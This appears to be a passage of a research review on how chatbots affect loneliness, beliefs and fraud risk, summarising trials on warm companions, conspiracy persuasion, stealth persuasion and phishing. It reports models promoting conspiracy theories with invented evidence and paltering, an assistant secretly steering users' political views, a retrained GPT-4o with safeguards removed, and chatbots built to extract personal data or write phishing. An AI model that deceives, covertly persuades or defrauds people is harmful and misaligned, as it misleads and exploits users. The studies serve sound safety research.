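People's mood was about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this benefit also faded over the month. Before and after the trial, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, which Kirk and colleagues combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Neither score differed between people who used the warm and cold versions.

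Unlike the Replika trial, this one was large enough for the lack of a difference to be informative. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, the plausible range was from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10. A regulator considering a limit on warmth could conclude that it would somewhat reduce the average user's early enjoyment but have very little effect on their wellbeing, at least over a month.

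People who talked about their feelings with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy with it. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took time away from something more useful. The chatbot was a general-purpose model with no training in therapy.

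#### The peak at moderate warmth

Appeal, attachment, friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. For example, a user who would enjoy a few jokes from a chatbot may be put off if it claims to have had a childhood.

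To place existing products on the same scale, they gave 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same 100 test messages, and another model scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, already more than halfway from the unsteered model to the dose with the strongest effect. These scores come from single replies, and a product could behave differently over months of use.

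### What a "number needed to harm" of 23 means

Averages can't show whether a particular person is becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also tracked each participant's liking and wanting over time. Liking was how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot, and wanting was how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. Addiction researchers distinguish the two because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

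| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. The pattern was more common with warm versions than with cold ones, and they expressed the difference as a "number needed to harm". This figure from epidemiology is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected:

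number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number for warm versions compared with cold ones was 23, or about 4.3 extra people in every 100. It was also 23 for talking about emotions instead of politics. For people who discussed emotions with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number was 11, or about 9 extra people in every 100. Of these comparisons, this last one is closest to how people use a companion chatbot.

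Kirk and colleagues also report odds ratios, which imply that roughly 21 in 100 users of the cold versions showed the pattern, compared with 25 in 100 users of the warm ones. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. For the combined comparison, the rates are roughly 18 and 27 in 100.

The trial compared a warm AI with a colder one, so it can't show how many of the 21 in 100 would have been spared if they had never used a chatbot. The versions with λ below zero were also colder than the typical model on the market, so making a current product a little warmer would probably change the figures by less than 4.3 in 100.

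The pattern is also not a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by the direction of their two trends, so someone who found the chats slightly duller and was a little sadder in the last week could count. Severe dependence means pursuing something despite harm to one's health or livelihood, and the trial did not find that. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier five-week trial of 149 people in which those who used chatbots socially every day grew more attached to them but not more dependent. The figure of 23 is best read as an early sign that a chatbot's warmth can lead some people to keep wanting chats they enjoy less.

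### Chatbots that agree, and two weeks without AI

A chatbot could also affect how people feel about their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. One version affirmed whatever the user thought, a neutral version set out several perspectives, and a third questioned the user's views. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no AI.

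Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than users of the neutral one. They ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The analysis suggests that people were less satisfied when the chatbot seemed to understand them almost as well as their friends did. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

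In a separate experiment with 500 people, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. They chose it mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, and seldom for the quality of its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

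Most trials give people a chatbot, but in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. They also saw more people in person, but their mood and wider wellbeing did not change.

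This is surprising because few of the participants used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. Some said that without it they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, and Zhao and colleagues think an assistant may displace these small exchanges. If so, some of the social harm of AI comes from uses that rules on companion chatbots would not cover.

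The evidence for this is still limited. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks in a study about wellbeing may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for this. Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the ban ended, but the two-week group also reported still using AI less.

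### Chatbots built for treatment

Therabot, a conversational agent that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy, provides the strongest case that such agents can improve mental health. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports results for 106 people diagnosed with major depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. Participants said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

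The 51% is a change from where people started, and some people with depression get better without treatment, particularly if they join a trial when they feel at their worst. The comparison with the control group is therefore a better guide to Therabot's effect. That group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from having something attentive to talk to.

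*Flourish* is a newer app that aims to stop problems before they need treatment. Its chatbot, Sunnie, holds short conversations with users and recommends exercises from research on wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial with students at several American colleges. According to De Freitas, students with the app had better emotional and general wellbeing, were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those without it. The control group received nothing, so this trial also doesn't show how much a different daily activity would have helped.

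A small pilot trial suggests that a model's instructions matter as well as the model. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) compared three groups among 60 Afghan women living with Taliban restrictions and, in some cases, domestic violence. One group talked to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgemental and sensitive to trauma, the second used GPT-4 without those instructions, and the third was on a waiting list. The researchers concluded that the supportive instructions shaped the outcome more than the model did. With so few women in each group, chance could easily have produced part of the difference between groups.

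Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and found the same division. The evidence was strongest that therapy chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term, and still at an early stage that companions relieve loneliness lastingly. They warn against using results from therapy chatbots to support claims about companions. A company that sells a companion app cannot cite Therabot as evidence that the app is good for people.

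### Why brief studies find relief and longer ones mostly do not

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One session to one week | Videos, a journal, a task assistant, a stranger | Less lonely after each session, with no build-up |
| UBC | Two weeks | A human peer, a journal | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Word games | No average difference |
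| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Colder versions | Better mood at first, no difference in health |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Six weeks | No app | Better wellbeing |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different things. Brief experiments measure how lonely people feel at that moment. Longer trials use questionnaires such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they feel that, for example, "there is no one I can turn to". A pleasant conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood without changing that rating. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood improved after conversations but their psychosocial health did not change.

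Novelty explains some of the rest, because a single session measures a warm chatbot's appeal at its highest, before users tire of it.

The results also depend on the comparison group. An AI companion compares well with a YouTube video but poorly with a fellow student who might become a friend. The fair comparison is with whatever the user would otherwise have done, which for someone awake and alone at 3 a.m. may well be watching a video.

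Length alone can't explain the different results, because the Flourish trial lasted six weeks and found benefits. Its control group was easy to outperform, but the app also offered exercises that students could keep using after closing it. Therabot's users had diagnosed conditions, so they had more room to improve than a sample of the general public. The longer companion trials might have found more benefit if they had recruited only very lonely people, as Dunn's remark about the elderly implies.

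### What the trials miss

Trials of this size are unlikely to detect rare, severe harm. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 1,996 people had at least one conversation. They could press a button to stop and report harm, but used it only for technical faults. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has not happened to any of *n* people, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is about 1 in 670. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one in 10,000 users each month, the trial would have had only an 18% chance of including even one such person, but a service with 10 million users would have 1,000 cases a month. The button would also have missed any harm that participants did not recognise or report.

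Few, if any, minors took part in these trials. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, the youngest participant in the Replika trial was 18, and the student trials took place at universities. It would be hard to justify assigning 14-year-olds to a chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it. Lawmakers worry most about children, but rules to protect them therefore have to rest on surveys, individual cases and inference from adults.

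Most of the trials also lasted only two to six weeks, whereas the companion relationships that concern people can last for years. Length of use may matter. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, whereas the time they spent on it each day made no difference. But long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways, because they chose when to start.

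Finally, people in trials use a chatbot because a researcher has asked them to, often for ten minutes a day. The users of most concern chose their companion themselves and may talk to it for hours. Researchers can't ethically assign anyone to such heavy use, but they could pay heavy users of companion apps to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users.

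## Experiments on persuasion: correcting and spreading false beliefs

Experiments on persuasion measure what people believe, whereas the companionship trials mostly measured how people feel. They can test dual use more directly, because a researcher can tell the same model to argue for the truth with some people and against it with others. Most models that are allowed to lie spread false beliefs about as well as they correct them. Telling them to argue truthfully removes much of the harmful effect and leaves the helpful one largely intact. Hidden persuasion in ordinary use has had a far smaller effect, partly because few conversations provide an opportunity for it.

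### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The most direct test is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for the theory with a randomly chosen half of them and against it with the other half. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants rated the theory again afterwards.

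Choosing unsure people allowed a fair comparison between arguing for a belief and arguing against it. If the chatbot had argued with firm believers in one group and firm sceptics in the other, any difference in results could have come from the people instead of the arguments.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organisation, had retrained to refuse almost nothing. Its instructions were to argue as a confident expert, and it was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. An automated fact-check across the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so when belief rose, it nearly always became less accurate.

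Although the averages don't show it, the truth had an advantage in producing large changes in belief. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

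Participants liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that corrected them, and said it told them more that was new to them. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more in the misled group. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they half believed, so a chatbot arguing for the theory was partly agreeing with them. Training a model on ratings like these would reward it for misleading people.

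### Ordinary safeguards and the truth constraint

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, but the safeguards made no clear difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, the same rate as the retrained version.

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the standard model but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This requirement cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds but did not significantly change the helpful effect.

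| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o retrained to refuse almost nothing | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with the truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. These figures imply that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the improvement, and the model's failure to follow its instructions accounts for the rest.

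The comparison between experiments has some weaknesses. Costello and colleagues recruited the third group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the constrained model, and this group was on average about 11 years younger than the second. The new instructions also both withdrew the model's permission to invent evidence and required it to be accurate, and the first change alone might have produced part of the effect. The third experiment did, however, randomly assign which side the chatbot took, and arguing against the theory changed people's beliefs more than twice as much as arguing for it.

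### Misleading people with true statements

Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose under the truth constraint, although few of the model's claims were false. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing that a government covered up a crash could accurately describe past cases of official secrecy and point out that some files remain closed, while leaving out the physical evidence that explains the crash.

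Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was common even when the model was free to lie. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. A filter that checked each sentence for accuracy would have passed most of what the model wrote in those conversations. To catch paltering, a filter would have to assess whether the whole argument leads to a true conclusion, which is harder because it also requires detecting omissions.

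### How models differ in their willingness to mislead

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models of the time, each with its maker's default safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
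| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. On average, someone using GPT-5.2 to spread a conspiracy theory would have reduced belief in that theory. The other three models mostly complied. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini but raised belief at least as much, which is further evidence that a persuader doesn't need many lies.

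To decide whether a model had complied, the team used a measure from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). It counts any attempt to shape someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not the attempt succeeds, because an argument that fails with one person may work on another. In the original test, models talked with simulated users about 600 topics, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join the terrorist group ISIS.

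In February 2026, FAR.AI published a retest of newer models, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues). It found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts. The two models refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control over AI, whereas earlier models had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including requests to argue for mass murder.

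These results differed from one model version to the next. GPT-5.1 usually agreed to argue for conspiracy theories in the retest, but its successor mostly declined to in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, but Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever did. The two tests used different instructions, and one had real participants, so it is unclear how much the models changed. To find out whether a product would mislead people on request, a regulator would have to test the current version in more than one way.

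### Correction, and what people would post

At the end of each experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have lied to them. These participants then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after talking to GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

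This shows that people will give up a false belief they formed a few minutes earlier. Outside an experiment, few victims of deception hear the truth so soon, and even fewer hear it from someone with a complete record of the lies. The researchers could not ethically send people home misled, so they could not test whether the belief would become harder to correct after a month.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory clearly changed what people were willing to post more than arguing for it did. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Among people who heard the case for it, the share willing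 to post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and chance could explain either increase. Gemini produced no clear change.

People who privately found a theory more believable were therefore mostly unwilling to say so in public. The researchers suggest that participants were wary of sharing something false, partly to protect their reputations. If so, the result may not hold for someone whose online friends already believe the theory and would welcome the post.

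### Why the arguments work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated which features make a chatbot good at correcting conspiracy beliefs. Their participants held such beliefs, with an average starting confidence of about 81 out of 100. In the first of two experiments, they changed one chatbot feature at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
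| None | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| A warning that the AI would try to change the user's mind | 9.1 |
| Presentation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without evidence, the chatbot used stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy, which had little effect. A chatbot told only to inform did as well as one told to persuade, so the effect seems to come from the evidence rather than the intent to persuade. However, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may still help a little.

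In the second experiment, a conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation on an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the person's reasons achieved about 79% of the full effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require a long exchange or a relationship with the chatbot.

Believers respond to evidence, which is encouraging, but the conspiracy experiments that let the AI lie show that invented evidence can also persuade people. Someone in the middle of a conversation usually has no way to tell real evidence from invented.

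#### The advantage of volume

AI can also shift political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had helped choose the ten British policy questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale.

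Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' performance. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive a group was, while the number of accurate claims tracked it less well. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

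This seems to conflict with the finding in *Just the Facts* that halving the length of replies did not make them less effective. But those shorter replies kept about two-thirds of their claims, whereas slowing the AI left only about a third. The topics also differed. A few good facts may be enough to undermine a specific false story, while a policy question has many sides, and each additional argument may persuade people whom earlier ones did not.

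#### Money and memory

In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. Charities could use this ability to raise money, but fraudsters could also use it, as the next section discusses.

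When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Corrections of conspiracy beliefs may last longer, since the effect was largely unchanged after two months in an earlier experiment that *Just the Facts* cites. None of these experiments measured how long a false conspiracy belief lasts, because the researchers corrected it within minutes.

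### Persuaders that people can check

People are better at resisting being misled when they know some of the answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a ten-question quiz that paid for correct answers. Most had a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose secret task was to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money for succeeding.

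People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when arguing for the wrong one. Human partners changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

Deception looks stronger than honest help in these figures partly because people were already getting most questions right, which left more correct answers to spoil than mistakes to fix. As a share of the answers each could change, honest help had the larger effect. Honest help from Claude eliminated about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone, while deception spoiled about 22% of the answers they would have got right.

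Claude's influence also faded during the quiz, while the human partners' did not. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once people had stayed confident in a correct answer that Claude disputed, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a chatbot in a lie therefore offers some protection, but people can do this only if they already know the truth about something it says. The participants who discussed policy with Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders seldom had that knowledge, and neither does someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness.

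### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments the researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the normal assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

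Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question measure, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

One reason is that the opportunity seldom arose. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and put suggested topics on the home page. Even with these changes, 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject.

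The arguments were also weak when they appeared. The passages about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received at least one such argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A company could make its assistant argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Participants found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the normal assistant, and they were less willing to recommend it or continue with it.

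Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than in real life. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and few participants probably had firm views on basic income. Other features probably made persuasion harder. Participants knew the study might expose them to persuasion, and the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. A one-point effect would matter in a close election if the assistant had tens of millions of users.

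The result is most reassuring about the risk of a company trying to shift the opinions of people who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. It is much less reassuring about users who ask whether the government is hiding something, because they have already raised the subject themselves. The conspiracy experiments are closer to the second case, but their participants were also paid and had only one conversation. The experiments therefore can't show how many people bring such suspicions to a chatbot unprompted, or what happens to someone who returns to the subject every night for months.

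### Consequences for designers

The truth constraint was an instruction, so a propagandist setting up their own chatbot would leave it out. GPT-5.2 is the more useful example because it mostly stayed truthful even when its instructions permitted lying. Training a model to behave this way protects against customers who misuse a provider's service, but FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that further training can remove a model's safeguards. Anyone with the skill can do this to a model whose weights are public.

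Truthfulness seems cheap compared with other safeguards, since it left the chatbot's ability to correct false beliefs largely intact. By the reasoning of the earlier worked example, a measure that costs little if it proves needless is worth adopting even on weak evidence. These experiments did not measure every cost, though. A novelist may want a convincing speech for a cult leader, and a student may want to practise against the best case for a position that is wrong. A designer would have to let the model write such things while preventing it from presenting them to someone as fact. (Written rules on truthfulness come up later, with the other design guidelines.)

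Designers can also be open about a chatbot's purpose. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its corrections, and neither did instructing the AI to inform rather than persuade. A health service using a chatbot to correct false beliefs about vaccines would therefore have little reason to hide that aim.

Correcting people may not teach them to judge for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fakes. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone right after these sessions, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. Their unaided accuracy before the sessions did not change significantly. This suggests that they learned little, but it is less clear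 that they lost a skill. Each person judged only four new items at a time, so chance or a harder set of items may explain some of the decline.

Participants rarely noticed false claims, so user complaints would be a poor way to detect a chatbot that misleads people. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits instead, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers. Outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and check whether the answers change. In their own experiment, however, an auditor using a single neutral account could have missed the pattern, because the assistant argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. Detecting this would take several test accounts with different opinions, each used long enough to reveal its user's views to the assistant.

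## Fraud and the extraction of private information

Fraudsters also need people to believe something false, but above all they need to keep a victim's trust until the victim hands over money or information. In small trials, language models won that kind of trust at least as well as trained people did. Criminals already use these models, though neither company reports nor police figures show how much fraud depends on AI.

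### Trust as a form of labour

Romance-baiting is a scam in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online, often for weeks, and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. In one division with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust by text, and senior staff then took the money.

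The workers who built trust wrote to the target every day, remembered details of the target's life and seemed to care, much as a good companion chatbot does. A language model can do the same with thousands of people at once.

Labour costs also limit whom scammers pursue. Winning someone's trust takes weeks of work, so scammers drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. If conversational AI lowered those costs, scammers would have less reason to drop these people.

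In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) measured the cost of running a simpler scam, in which a seller offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, had ten AI models each play both seller and buyer in 1,200 conversations. The simulated buyer paid in 61% of them. This rate doesn't show how people would behave, because the buyers had instructions to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. The study is more informative about cost, which was about 1.5 cents per conversation for both sides.

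At that price, a scammer asking for $35 would break even if about one person in 2,300 paid. If the scammer instead used a worker who cost $2 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each chat (both invented figures), one person in 70 would have to pay. Neither calculation includes the cost of fake accounts or of moving the money.

Long deceptions cost more, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for AI. None of them described an operation that had fully automated building trust with victims. The interviews ended in 2025, and falling AI prices may have changed this since. If AI does replace these workers, gangs may traffic fewer people but defraud more victims.

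### AI against human operators

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build the kind of trust these scams depend on. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan adapted from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

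Of the 22 people who finished, ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. They also rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust and connection, and the difference was statistically significant.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the trial doesn't show that AI outperforms experienced criminals. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. Volunteers sent the AI most of their messages, which could be a cause of their trust as well as a result of it. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The rest had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's first message.

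For ethical reasons, the researchers could not imitate the crime more closely by asking for money or pretending to be in love, and they monitored the chats for signs of distress. Even this mild version caused some hurt, and one volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

### Chatbots built to collect personal details

A chatbot can exploit trust without posing as human. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which paired each of three language models with four kinds of behaviour. One kind was ordinary conversation. The other three tried to collect personal details by asking outright, by helping first and then asking, or by offering empathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences.

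The researchers also checked some answers against the details participants had given the recruitment service and confirmed that 40 people had given false information.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Personal details revealed | Perceived privacy risk | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Fewest | Low | 3 |
| Empathy and reassurance | More | Low | 4 |
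| Help first, then questions | Most | High | 17 |
| Direct questions | Most | High | 16 |

Zhan and colleagues call the empathic strategy the most effective, although it collected less information than the blunter ones. This is reasonable from a thief's point of view, since one true address is more useful than several invented ones. Blunt questions put people on their guard, whereas participants trusted the empathic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and none reported discomfort. A few found its stories inauthentic.

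People were also far more likely to disclose personal information in conversation than on a form. When the researchers offered a form asking for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that collected data.

People mostly revealed mild details, such as their age, hobbies and country. Health and income came up less often. Each person had only one conversation, and some may have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the researchers. The researchers hid the study's purpose until the end, then let people withdraw their data. They ran the models on university computers so that no company would receive the conversations. They decided against publishing the conversations because they could not reliably anonymize them.

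### AI-written phishing

Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get someone to open a link or give away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target, and this tailoring used to take a person time.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared phishing messages from AI and human experts in a test on 101 people. Among those who received fully automated messages, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for the experts' messages, compared with 12% of a control group. Human help raised the AI's rate only to 56%. However, with about 25 people per group, the true rates for AI and experts could differ by more than 20 percentage points. The study also used models from 2024.

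A much larger field experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of personalisation. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues looked up information about the owners of 7,700 email addresses and had a model write to them. Personalisation increased clicks by a factor of 2.4, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study. Skilled human attackers could presumably get a similar gain, but AI makes it affordable to personalise every message.

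In Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked on at least one AI-written phishing email. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether emails written by people would have drawn more clicks. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults AI-written messages with four levels of detail about their jobs. With each additional level, the odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28%. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did a request through an unusual channel.

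In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-written messages much less suspicious than real phishing (2.75 compared with 4.44 out of 5). But the raters were not the people the messages targeted, so they could not notice wrong details about the targets.

Both rating studies avoided deceiving anyone, but as a result they measured opinions instead of behaviour. Even the studies that counted clicks did not measure how often a theft would succeed, because many people who open a link would still refuse to enter a password or send money.

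### Records of real fraud

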